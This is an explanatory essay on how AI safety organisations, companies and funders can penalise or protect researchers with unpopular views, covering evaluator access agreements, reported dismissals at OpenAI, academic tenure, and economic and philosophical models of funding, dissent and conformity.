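# Protecting dissenting researchers in AI safety organisations

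## Unpopular views, their penalties and the organisations concerned

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep AI systems under human control and estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Most of them work for a company, nonprofit, university or government, each of which has some stake in what they find. Sometimes a researcher reaches a conclusion that their employer or main funder will dislike, and must decide whether to publish it.

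A researcher might test her company's newest model and find that a safeguard the company has advertised fails one time in five. If she publishes the result, she may lose her job, her shares and the goodwill of the people who will judge her next application. If she softens it, she keeps all three but misleads her readers a little. If she withholds it, nobody outside the company learns that the result exists.

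Whole organisations face the same choice. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI, and it depends on AI companies for access to their systems. In 2026 it examined a private version of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, along with other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published both findings, although the first was probably unwelcome to people who want Anthropic to stop its work, and the second to Anthropic itself.

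A heterodox researcher is one whose considered view on a substantive matter is unpopular with colleagues, managers or funders. Which views are unpopular depends on where the researcher works. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but glad to be free to say so. The blogger thezvi collects both remarks in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of extinction.

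At a nonprofit whose donors give because they fear human extinction, an unpopular opinion may be that the risk is overstated. Others may be that the organisation's best-known test measures very little, or that the organisation should close because its cooperation with AI companies does more harm than good. On a safety team inside a company, a member may think the team's restrictions make useful products worse without any benefit. All these people have the same reason to keep quiet, even though they would agree about almost nothing.

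The standing of a view can also change quickly. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a slower pace of development. By mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of "pacing" the research.

### Who pays, who can dismiss and who approves publication

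Investors and customers pay for a company's safety team, and the company's managers can dismiss the team's members. In the United States, managers can usually do so "at will", meaning at any time and without giving a reason. Most OpenAI staff work on those terms, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out.

The company also decides what its researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Management held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A blocked comparison might contain a trade secret, or it might just be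 weak or embarrassing, but its author cannot show outsiders which without publishing it. In an earlier public dispute over research at Google, executives promised staff a clearer review process after the company had ousted two prominent researchers and rejected their work, according to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News.

A nonprofit is funded by donations and grants. Its director and board can dismiss staff. It formally approves its own publications, but in practice an evaluator such as METR needs resources that only AI companies have. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors with making its recent hiring possible, and METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. The same page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided model access and tokens, the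 units companies use to measure model usage.

AI companies attach conditions to the access they give outside evaluators. Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for review and approval, though this requirement did not apply to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's permission to publish. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms for another evaluator, Apollo Research. OpenAI may not request a redaction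 merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

A company that can redact a report has considerable power over it, even if it can't veto the conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers who doubt the conclusions therefore have little evidence to check them against.

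Besides those limits on the nonprofit as a whole, an employee who disagrees with the nonprofit may face another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which METR applies to information that includes its funding and its relationships with AI companies. An employee who came to think METR was too close to a company might not be free to publish the facts she needed to make her case.

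At a university centre, the university pays some salaries and outside grants pay the rest. Tenured professors are hard to dismiss and choose what they publish. Researchers on fixed-term contracts may have the same freedom to publish, but their posts end when the funding runs out, so their careers can depend on the funder or the professor who holds the grant.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, and the staff are usually public employees. The state must follow more procedure to dismiss them than an at-will employer would, but the parent department normally has a say in what they publish. A minister who has announced that AI is safe, or that it is an emergency, may discourage dissent from that position much as a donor with firm opinions might.

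### Dissent, whistleblowing and complaints of misconduct

Dissent is open disagreement with the prevailing view of an organisation or a field, whether or not anyone has done wrong. Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A misconduct complaint accuses a particular person of something like harassment or fabricating data. One researcher could do all three by arguing in a seminar that her company's main safety method will fail on stronger models, telling a regulator that the company reported a test it never ran, and filing a complaint that her manager bullied a colleague.

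A rule designed for one kind of dissent fits other kinds badly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that whistleblower statutes for private-sector staff generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside them. A wider statute that protected every sincere warning of danger would help a researcher who thinks her company is reckless, but not one who thinks the danger is exaggerated and so has no warning to give. Misconduct procedures require an accused person, and nobody is accused in a dispute over whether a test measures anything.

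Protections for dissent also have gaps. A policy that promises a written answer to every technical objection does not provide anonymity to someone reporting fraud. Academic freedom covers a professor's opinions about a company but does not entitle her to publish its documents.

Companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee, as Transformer notes. They can also give a misconduct finding as the reason for removing someone who has dissented. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the allegation.

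### Penalties, from the visible to the invisible

Retaliation means penalising a person because they spoke. Dismissal is the easiest form to see, since it has a date and somebody has to announce it. Non-renewal is harder to see because the employer only has to let a contract run out. A refused grant is harder still, because the funder has usually turned down many other applications in the same round.

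Losing access to models or data can end a line of research, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its owner's consent. Reuters reports that outside experts are worried about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. A company that wanted a gentler reviewer could leave a severe one out of the next round without expelling her.

Losing shares is a penalty found only in companies. Staff receive part of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a set time, so a dismissed employee can lose large future payouts. Even vested shares have been at risk. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million when he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company.

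Some penalties leave almost no trace. Conference organisers may not invite a researcher, a former manager may give a lukewarm reference over the telephone, or a colleague planning a joint paper may choose someone easier to work with.

To prove retaliation, a researcher has to identify a decision, who made it and why. When an organiser leaves her name off a list, nobody records the decision, and she may never learn that the list existed. Even when she knows about a decision, she still has to establish whether the same committee would have backed a conventional proposal of equal quality from her. If ten committees reject her, each may have a plausible explanation. Most researchers also get rejections, and one with unpopular opinions may wrongly read all of hers as punishment.

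Self-censorship, which means withholding a view for fear of the consequences, is hard to count because it leaves no case to investigate. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is one side's report about people he did not name, but people who are afraid to speak seldom provide stronger evidence. An organisation that has never punished a dissenter may be tolerant, or its staff may have learned to withhold some views.

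### Tenure and the other protections

Tenure has addressed part of this problem in universities for about a century. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940) gives the standard American definition. After a probationary period of no more than seven years, a teacher or investigator should have a permanent post, which the university may end "only for adequate cause", except in cases of retirement for age or a genuine financial emergency. A note to the statement extends the word "teacher" to researchers without teaching duties, so the principle covers a safety researcher at a university centre if the university gives her an appointment of that kind.

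Much of the protection comes from the procedure. If possible, a faculty committee and the governing board should both consider a dismissal for cause. If the facts are disputed, the accused receives the charges in writing before the hearing, may bring an adviser and may speak in her own defence. The university also keeps a full record in such cases. If the charge is incompetence, other scholars, from her own institution or elsewhere, should testify. A tenured person who is dismissed still receives at least a year's salary, unless the cause involves moral turpitude.

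Under the statement, tenure serves to protect freedom in teaching, research and outside activities, and to provide enough economic security to attract able people. Sitze (2022), in *The Strange, Secret History of Tenure*, traces both purposes to the life tenure of American federal judges. The AAUP's founding declaration of 1915 compared a professor's relation to the trustees with a judge's relation to the president who appoints him. Trustees and presidents do not control the conclusions of the people they appoint, and so do not have to answer for them. Companies have no such tradition, and readers tend to take a paper from a company's safety team as the company's own position.

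Tenure secures a post and a salary, but a tenured professor can still lose grants, invitations and access to models. Researchers on probation should in principle have the same academic freedom as everyone else, but they have to exercise it in front of the people who will decide whether they stay. Sitze records several criticisms of tenure, including that it shelters lazy or badly behaved professors and that it fails to protect the great majority of people who now teach and do research. Some employers and funders could offer part of the protection of tenure through a long rolling contract or a grant that moves with the researcher.

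Job security makes it slow and expensive to remove someone for a view. When there are several funders, a researcher dropped by one may find another with different opinions. Internal rules on dissent require managers to hear and answer objections without harming the objector's career. If these protections fail, the law can compensate or reinstate some people afterwards, mostly those who reported something covered by a statute.

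### Telling a bad argument from an unpopular one

All of these protections have to allow for the fact that organisations should sometimes penalise researchers. If a director never ended a contract over poor work, the quality of the institute's research would soon suffer. But when a director declines to renew the contract of a researcher who wrote an unpopular paper, she will say that the reasoning was weak, whether or not that was her motive. She may sincerely believe it and still be wrong, because most arguments have faults and people look harder for them when they dislike the conclusion.

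AI safety has fewer accepted methods than older sciences for an outsider to check disputed work against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and finds no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Even full access to the data does not always help. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The AAUP remedy of calling other scholars as witnesses is also weaker in a small field, where the witnesses may share funders and opinions with the people who brought the charge.

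An accusation of rule-breaking raises the same difficulty, as in OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers called the reasons a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the cause was the way he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, though an OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI also objected to the use of Signal, a private messaging app, but said that this was not the sole reason.

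To judge between them, an outsider would have to know what information went to whom, and whether OpenAI dismissed other people who broke the same rules but held no unwelcome opinions. Neither side's public account is enough to settle this. A company can have honest reasons to withhold such details, and dismissed employees have an interest in describing their case as retaliation. The 1940 procedure would have produced a written charge and a record of the hearing, though it would not have guaranteed the right verdict.

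## Models of job security, funding and diversity of opinion

Economists and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of research communities, and several are relevant to whether researchers with unorthodox views should be protected. Each model leaves out nearly everything about real organisations to isolate one mechanism. The models cannot establish how often that mechanism operates, but they show which assumptions a conclusion needs. Anyone who runs or funds an AI safety organisation can then check whether those assumptions hold there.

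### Why an employer might give up the power to dismiss

The best-known economic case for tenure is about hiring rather than free speech. *Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) models a university department as a labour market whose members help to choose their new colleagues. Administrators cannot easily judge candidates in a specialised field, so they rely on the department's existing members. But if a university keeps only its best staff, a professor would be unwise to recommend anyone better than himself. The blog post *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010) argues that professors who risked their own jobs by hiring well would make sure to hire only incompetent people. Tenure removes that risk, and Carmichael concludes that a university needs it if departments are to pick the best candidates.

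This argument is about able newcomers, so it applies less well to heterodox ones. A tenured professor need not fear a clever applicant, but he may still dislike her opinions, and he will be voting on appointments for decades. A department whose secure members agree with each other can keep hiring people who share their views. The argument also depends on staff having a say in hiring. Carmichael extends it to other organisations where they do, but it gives no reason for tenure where a director or manager chooses alone.

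*The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts* raises a difficult question for any theory that universities gain something special from tenure, namely why they have been moving away from it. The paper also discusses Freeman's 1977 theory that tenure compensates cautious people for the risk that their research will come to nothing. The paper's objection is that other employers also have cautious workers with unpredictable output, and manage to pay them without having to forgive very poor performance.

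*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a reason why an employer might want to forgive failure. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has two years and two methods. The familiar method succeeds half the time in each year. The new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. If she uses the familiar method in both years, she can expect one success. If she tries the new method in the first year and switches back after a failure, she can expect 1.1. Her employer should therefore want her to try the new method, even though it will probably fail.

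But the new method fails in the first year 60% of the time, and the familiar one 50%. If the employer dismisses everyone who fails in the first year, a researcher who mainly wants to keep her job will choose the familiar method. If the employer guarantees both years and pays a bonus for success in the second, she will choose the new one, because it raises her chance of success in that year from 50% to 70%. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure and rewards long-term success. The contract must also provide job security and timely feedback on performance.

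Manso's contract for company managers includes share options that vest over a long period and golden parachutes, which are large payments to managers who lose their jobs. AI companies often use slow vesting without the job security. Slow vesting encourages a person to take risks under Manso's contract because she will still be there when they pay off, but if the company can dismiss her at any time, it encourages her to be careful because she could lose her unvested shares.

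A contract that rewards late success also needs someone who can recognise it. An engineer's new method can eventually be tested, but a researcher who predicts a catastrophe in fifteen years, or who argues that the usual risk estimates are far too high, may reach the end of even a long contract before anyone can tell whether she was right. Her employer then has to judge her reasoning instead, and must again distinguish a bad argument from an unpopular one.

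Security also has drawbacks, and *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when its benefits outweigh them. In the model, a product such as a drug has to pass through several stages of research, and it earns nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can do the practical work that moves the product forward or pursue another line of research that she finds more interesting. A university lets her choose, while a company makes her do the practical work and has to pay her more because scientists value the choice.

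Paying for control over scientists' work is worthwhile for a company at a given stage when p × V is greater than z, where p is the chance that the practical work succeeds, V is the value of success, and z is the extra pay a scientist would want if she were certain to be doing the work she likes less. If z is $50,000 and p is one in ten (both figures are invented), a company should direct its scientists' work only at stages where success is worth more than $500,000.

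An early success in research is worth much less than a late one, because the remaining stages can still fail. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten stages. If the first stage succeeds, there may be only a one in a thousand chance that the other nine will too, so the first success is worth about $10 million. At that point, it matters whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year. At the tenth stage it hardly matters, and the company just wants everyone working on the drug. Aghion and colleagues prove that research should move from university to company at most once, and never back.

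Moving a project from a university to a company too early can lower its chance of success. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with eight stages and academic pay set at zero, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance of success falls to 4.4%, because the company pays higher wages and so hires fewer scientists. Setting academic pay at zero favours the university. When academics have to be paid, a university can afford to start a project at an earlier stage than a company only if the pay gap between them, z, multiplied by the chance that scientists would choose the practical work anyway, is greater than the academic wage. A small pay gap may therefore not be enough. The paper cites estimates by Stern, based on biologists with several job offers, that put the gap at roughly 20–30%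 of salary. It acknowledges that this is not enormous, but suggests that the figure understates the university's advantage, because scientists who would demand far more to join a company probably never appear in such data.

They also explain why a company cannot simply promise its scientists freedom. Once the manager sees which work will pay best, she has a reason to break the promise, and she can do so just by buying laboratory equipment that suits only that work. A university can make the promise credibly, perhaps because its administrators gain less by interfering. A company's statement that its safety researchers may follow their own judgement is therefore worth little unless a contract or an outside body enforces it.

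This model fits AI safety poorly because it leaves out unwelcome results. Everyone in it would be glad to see the drug finished, and the only question is how to finish it cheaply. A safety researcher at an AI company, however, may find something that makes the product worth less. If a manager then moved her to another project, in the model this would be useful focus. A company has good reasons to direct the engineers who are finishing a safeguard before a launch, but those reasons do not apply to the person testing whether the safeguard works.

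### Why a field needs people on the less promising side

The argument for security has so far been about what an employer gains, but a field may also gain when some of its members work on ideas that most of them reject. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) shows how this can be true even when the majority has the better evidence.

Kitcher imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day, when Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist is perfectly rational, they all believe in phlogiston that morning and all abandon it when they hear the result. No individual has made a mistake, but anyone allocating chemists across the field would have wanted some on each side all along. Kitcher's real examples include Alexander du Toit,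 who went on defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces it required were impossibly large.

In Kitcher's mathematical version, a group of chemists wants to discover the structure of a molecule and has two methods. The chance that a method succeeds with n people using it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each additional person helps less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will succeed.

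Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 chemists, that p is 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse, and that k is 0.1 for both. If all 20 use the better method, they have a 43% chance of success. If 13 use it and seven use the worse one, the chance rises to 51%, because those seven would have added very little to the better method.

This result depends on the number of researchers, though. With the same methods but only five chemists, all five should use the better one. Kitcher's general condition is that a field should divide when the logarithm of p for the better method minus the logarithm of p for the worse one is less than k times the number of people. Large fields can therefore support more minority research than small ones, and a slightly worse method should get more of it than a hopeless one. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass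 of people work on them. If a method needs the whole workforce to reach its potential, splitting the workforce wastes people's effort.

Kitcher assumes that everyone will recognise the right answer once somebody finds it. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but AI safety researchers often cannot check whether a safeguard would hold against a much more capable system, so a minority that has found the answer might have trouble proving it. Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A field could in principle pay someone who accepts the majority view to work on the minority one, and would then need no heterodox researchers. That person might not work as hard as a believer like du Toit, however.

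His chemists know how promising each method is, but the scientists in a model that Kevin Zollman published in 2010 can find out only by using the methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the set-up with doctors choosing between two treatments. Each doctor uses the treatment she currently thinks is better, sees how her patients do, hears the results of the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. In Zollman's simulations, one treatment worked 50% of the time and the other 50.1%.

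If a few early trials of the better treatment go badly by chance and every doctor hears about them at once, they may all stop using it. No new evidence about it then arrives, so nobody discovers the mistake. When each doctor hears from only a couple of others, some miss the bad news, keep using the treatment, and eventually produce results that persuade the rest. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

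The history of stomach ulcers fits this pattern. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach, based on biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and they received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

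Zollman found that stubbornness, like isolation, could make disagreement last longer. Doctors who began with extreme beliefs kept testing even after a run of bad results. But if they were both stubborn and isolated, they never came to agree. A field therefore benefits when disagreement lasts long enough for people to test both options, and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* finds the same principle behind many other mechanisms that improve group decisions, from inertia in individuals to noisy communication between them.

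Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values and found that poor communication helped only when the group was small, the data scarce and the options hard to tell apart. With ten doctors, each making 1,000 trials a round, the advantage disappeared once the better treatment worked 52.5% of the time instead of 50.1%. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected group was right 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds.

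AI safety looks like that kind of field, since it is small, nobody can run thousands of trials of a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about which methods work at all. Rosenstock and colleagues would still advise caution, because they doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble which model. They also see better remedies than keeping people ignorant. A field can share all its data and rely on stubborn or exploratory researchers to keep testing the unfashionable option, or it can demand more evidence before it drops an idea. Job security makes it easier to be stubborn, but a stubborn doctor in Zollman's model helps her colleagues only by treating patients and reporting the results, not by repeating that they are wrong.

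### How a funder can change a field without changing anyone's mind

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) adds to these models an outside sponsor who chooses which researchers stay in the field. The paper begins with a disaster in heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists assumed that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save lives. Proving that a drug saves lives takes years, whereas an effect on heartbeat shows up in days or weeks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were prepared to measure heartbeats.

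Drug companies funded researchers who measured heartbeats. When Winkle came across possible fatal side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal, and went on to write textbooks and sit on official panels. Measuring heartbeats became standard practice, even among researchers without company money. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

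Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him. Holman and Bruner think that he and others like him were sincere and competent, and that the companies gave them the means to become influential. To show that this alone can mislead a research community, they modify Zollman's model. In their version, 20 researchers use slightly different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is. From time to time a newcomer replaces a researcher, and is most likely to learn the methods of whoever runs the most experiments. A sponsor pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods favour its product. The researchers change their beliefs only in response to evidence, yet the community chooses the worse treatment more often than it would without the sponsor.

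A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how fast this kind of selection can work. One funder supports a field of 100 researchers, 50 who hold view A and 50 who hold view B. Each round, the funder renews the grants of 90% of the A researchers and 60% of the B researchers, and the field fills its vacancies in proportion to the people who remain. After the first round, 45 A researchers and 30 B researchers are left. Of the 25 vacancies, 15 go to A researchers and 10 to B researchers, bringing the totals to 60 and 40. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, each round. After five rounds it is about 7.6 to 1, and 88% of the field holds view A.

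Now suppose a neutral funder, which renews 75% of each side, makes half of the decisions. The overall renewal rate becomes 82.5% for A and 67.5% for B, so the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of about 1.22 each round.

| Round | A's share with one partial funder | A's share when a neutral funder decides half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% |
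| 4 | 84% | 69% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% |

With the neutral funder, A takes ten rounds instead of five to reach 88% of the field. Nobody in the example has changed their mind or lied, and the arithmetic is the same whichever view is true. The partial funder doesn't need to dislike B, either. It might honestly believe that B researchers do weaker work, and it might be right.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, which outsiders can seldom verify, is that renewal depends on opinion. The second is that newcomers resemble the survivors. If newcomers were evenly split, A's share would still reach 73% after five rounds but would never exceed 80%. Tenure would also limit A's share, since ten B researchers whom no funder could remove would remain after any number of rounds.

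How the neutral funder chooses also matters. Holman and Bruner add a public agency to their model and try two policies. Under the first, the agency funds the most productive researchers. The sponsor's money has already made its favourites more productive, so the agency tends to fund them too, and the field ends up worse off than it was without the agency. Under the second policy, the agency ignores any work that the sponsor paid for when it judges a researcher's record, and the field does much better. In the 100-researcher example, a second funder that was swayed by publication records might renew 80% of A and 70% of B. A would then hold 79% after five rounds instead of 73%. That is still below 88%, because the second funder here makes half of the decisions in the sponsor's place, whereas Holman and Bruner's agency adds its money to the sponsor's.

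One of their findings goes against the usual case for diversity. Even with no sponsor, the community settled on the better treatment less often when the researchers' methods varied more, because some of the methods were misleading. Disagreement helped in Zollman's model partly because all the doctors could agree on whether a patient had recovered. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* reports a model in which moderate variety in standards does help under certain conditions, so the question is still open. For a young field without settled measurements, though, varied methods have a real drawback. Protecting every unusual method means protecting some bad ones, and a sponsor can later pick the bad ones that suit it.

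### Speaking, staying silent and leaving

Funders can select researchers by their views only when those views are known, and many researchers avoid this by keeping their views to themselves. In a simple model, a researcher speaks when the benefit she expects is greater than the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Suppose a researcher thinks her organisation's main safety test is useless. She would give up 20 months' pay to see it replaced, and she thinks speaking up has a 20% chance of achieving this, so the expected benefit is worth four months' pay to her. She also sees a 15% chance that speaking up would lead to her losing her job, which would cost her 40 months' pay in salary and shares. The expected loss is six months' pay, so she says nothing. The table shows how various protections might change her decision. All the numbers are invented.

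| Change | Expected benefit (months' pay) | Expected penalty (months' pay) | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20% × 20 = 4 | 15% × 40 = 6 | No |
| Tenure cuts the chance of dismissal to 5% | 4 | 5% × 40 = 2 | Yes |
| A portable grant halves the cost of dismissal | 4 | 15% × 20 = 3 | Yes |
| The law lets her recover a quarter of her losses | 4 | 15% × 30 = 4.5 | No |
| A formal dissent channel doubles her chance of success | 40% × 20 = 8 | 6 | Yes |
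| The same channel also identifies her to a hostile manager | 8 | 25% × 40 = 10 | No |

Tenure mostly reduces the probability of a penalty for dissent. Portable grants and a choice of funders mostly reduce the size of the penalty, because a dismissed researcher can continue working elsewhere. A formal dissent channel, a written procedure that obliges managers to answer objections, changes the expected benefit of dissenting. It can also raise or lower the probability of a penalty, depending on who reads the objection. Anti-retaliation law mainly reduces the size of the penalty, though the threat of a lawsuit may deter some managers from imposing one. None of these protections does much to prevent informal penalties, such as a lukewarm reference or not being invited to events.

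Few researchers formally weigh the risks and benefits of speaking up, and those who do have to guess the probabilities, partly from what happened to the last person who spoke. An organisation can therefore silence a large staff by penalising one of them, and a manager who dismisses a dissenter for an honest and unrelated reason may unintentionally have the same effect. Researchers also weigh only what they themselves care about, while most of the benefit of a correct objection goes to other people, whether the objection is that a danger is being ignored or that a lot of money is being spent to prevent something that will not happen. They will therefore stay silent in some cases where everyone else would gain from hearing them. However, protection also makes mistaken objections less risky to raise, and somebody has to spend time answering them.

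The table leaves out a third option, resigning. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

The possibility of leaving can make a researcher bolder. If she could easily find another job, she has less to fear from dismissal, and her managers know that they may lose her if they ignore her. But it can also leave an organisation without critics, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and those who remain find it easier to agree. If 40% of an organisation's B researchers and only 10% of its A researchers resign each year, B shrinks exactly as it did under the partial funder, even though the organisation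 has dismissed nobody.

Someone who leaves can still speak from outside, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. Employers try to prevent this with non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise a former employer. Such an agreement lets an employer remove an internal critic without facing that person's criticism in public. Loyalty can also be unhelpful, because a researcher who loves her organisation may keep quiet to avoid damaging it.

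### Agreement within organisations, disagreement between them

There is a good argument that an AI safety organisation need not employ people who disagree with it, though much of the above seems to imply that it should. Nobody expects an animal charity to employ people who are indifferent to animals. Suppose donors set up a nonprofit to campaign for a pause in AI development, and its staff took lower salaries to pursue that goal. A colleague who thinks AI poses no danger would want to debate that at every meeting, and others would have to answer her instead of working. She would be free to join or start a different nonprofit.

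The models support the argument that it can make sense for each small organisation to concentrate on one approach while the field as a whole covers several. In Kitcher's example, five chemists should all use the same method, while 20 should divide between methods. Some methods also need a critical mass of researchers, so two half-teams in one organisation may both be too small to achieve anything. In Zollman's model, the effects of an unlucky run of results spread fastest when everyone hears the same news at once. Separate organisations with different convictions may keep an unpopular approach alive for longer than one mixed organisation in which the majority gradually persuades the minority. Aghion and colleagues show why directed work is efficient near the end of a project.

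The argument justifies hiring for agreement about purpose, but managers can easily apply it to cases it doesn't cover. The nonprofit that campaigns for a pause has a fair reason to turn away an applicant who opposes one. It has a much weaker reason to dismiss an employee who fully supports a pause but has found that a statistic the organisation often cites is wrong. She is best placed to notice such an error, and the mission suffers if she keeps it to herself.

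Other organisations are also a poor substitute for internal dissent when they lack access to the evidence. If only a company's own staff can test an unreleased model, even a dozen sceptical nonprofits cannot replace a sceptic on the testing team, because they have no test results on which to base their opinions.

The argument fails most completely when the organisations share a funder. Suppose the 100 researchers in the selection example are instead 100 small organisations, each with staff who all hold view A or all hold view B, and a single funder renews 90% of the A organisations and 60% of the B organisations each round. After five rounds, 88 of them hold view A. A researcher who leaves an A organisation because she holds view B will then find that view A prevails at most of the others too. The directors of the remaining B organisations can also see the trend, and may start hiring people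 who hold view A.

Adding funders will not help if they all have the same preferences, since ten such donors produce the same 88% as one. Two funders with opposite biases can keep the field evenly split. If each decides half the cases, and one renews 90% of side A and 60% of side B while the other does the reverse, both sides have a 75% chance of renewal.

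## Experiments and surveys on speaking up

A researcher who keeps quiet to protect her salary and shares is being sensible, and a more secure job should make her bolder. But psychology experiments since the 1950s have shown that people also hide their opinions when nobody can dismiss them and they have almost nothing to lose. Job security does little to reduce that kind of silence. Surveys of professors, some of whom have the most secure jobs in research, give some idea of how much silence remains when dismissal is unlikely.

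### Conformity when little is at stake

The American psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known of these experiments and described it in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He put a male student in a group of seven to nine, showed the group a line, and asked each member in turn which of three other lines matched its length. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers on those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines without group pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time.

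The number of opponents mattered less than whether they all agreed. Students gave the wrong answer 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% of the time against three, but adding more made little difference. When Asch added one ally who gave the right answers, students made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors fell even when the dissenter was wrong. In a version where a single dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, the students' errors dropped to 9%.

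If this carries over to research, a dissenter helps even the colleagues who think she is wrong. Suppose one researcher at an institute says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%, while everyone else publicly puts it at about 20%. A colleague who privately thinks it is 2% may then find it easier to say so, although he disagrees with her even more than the others do.

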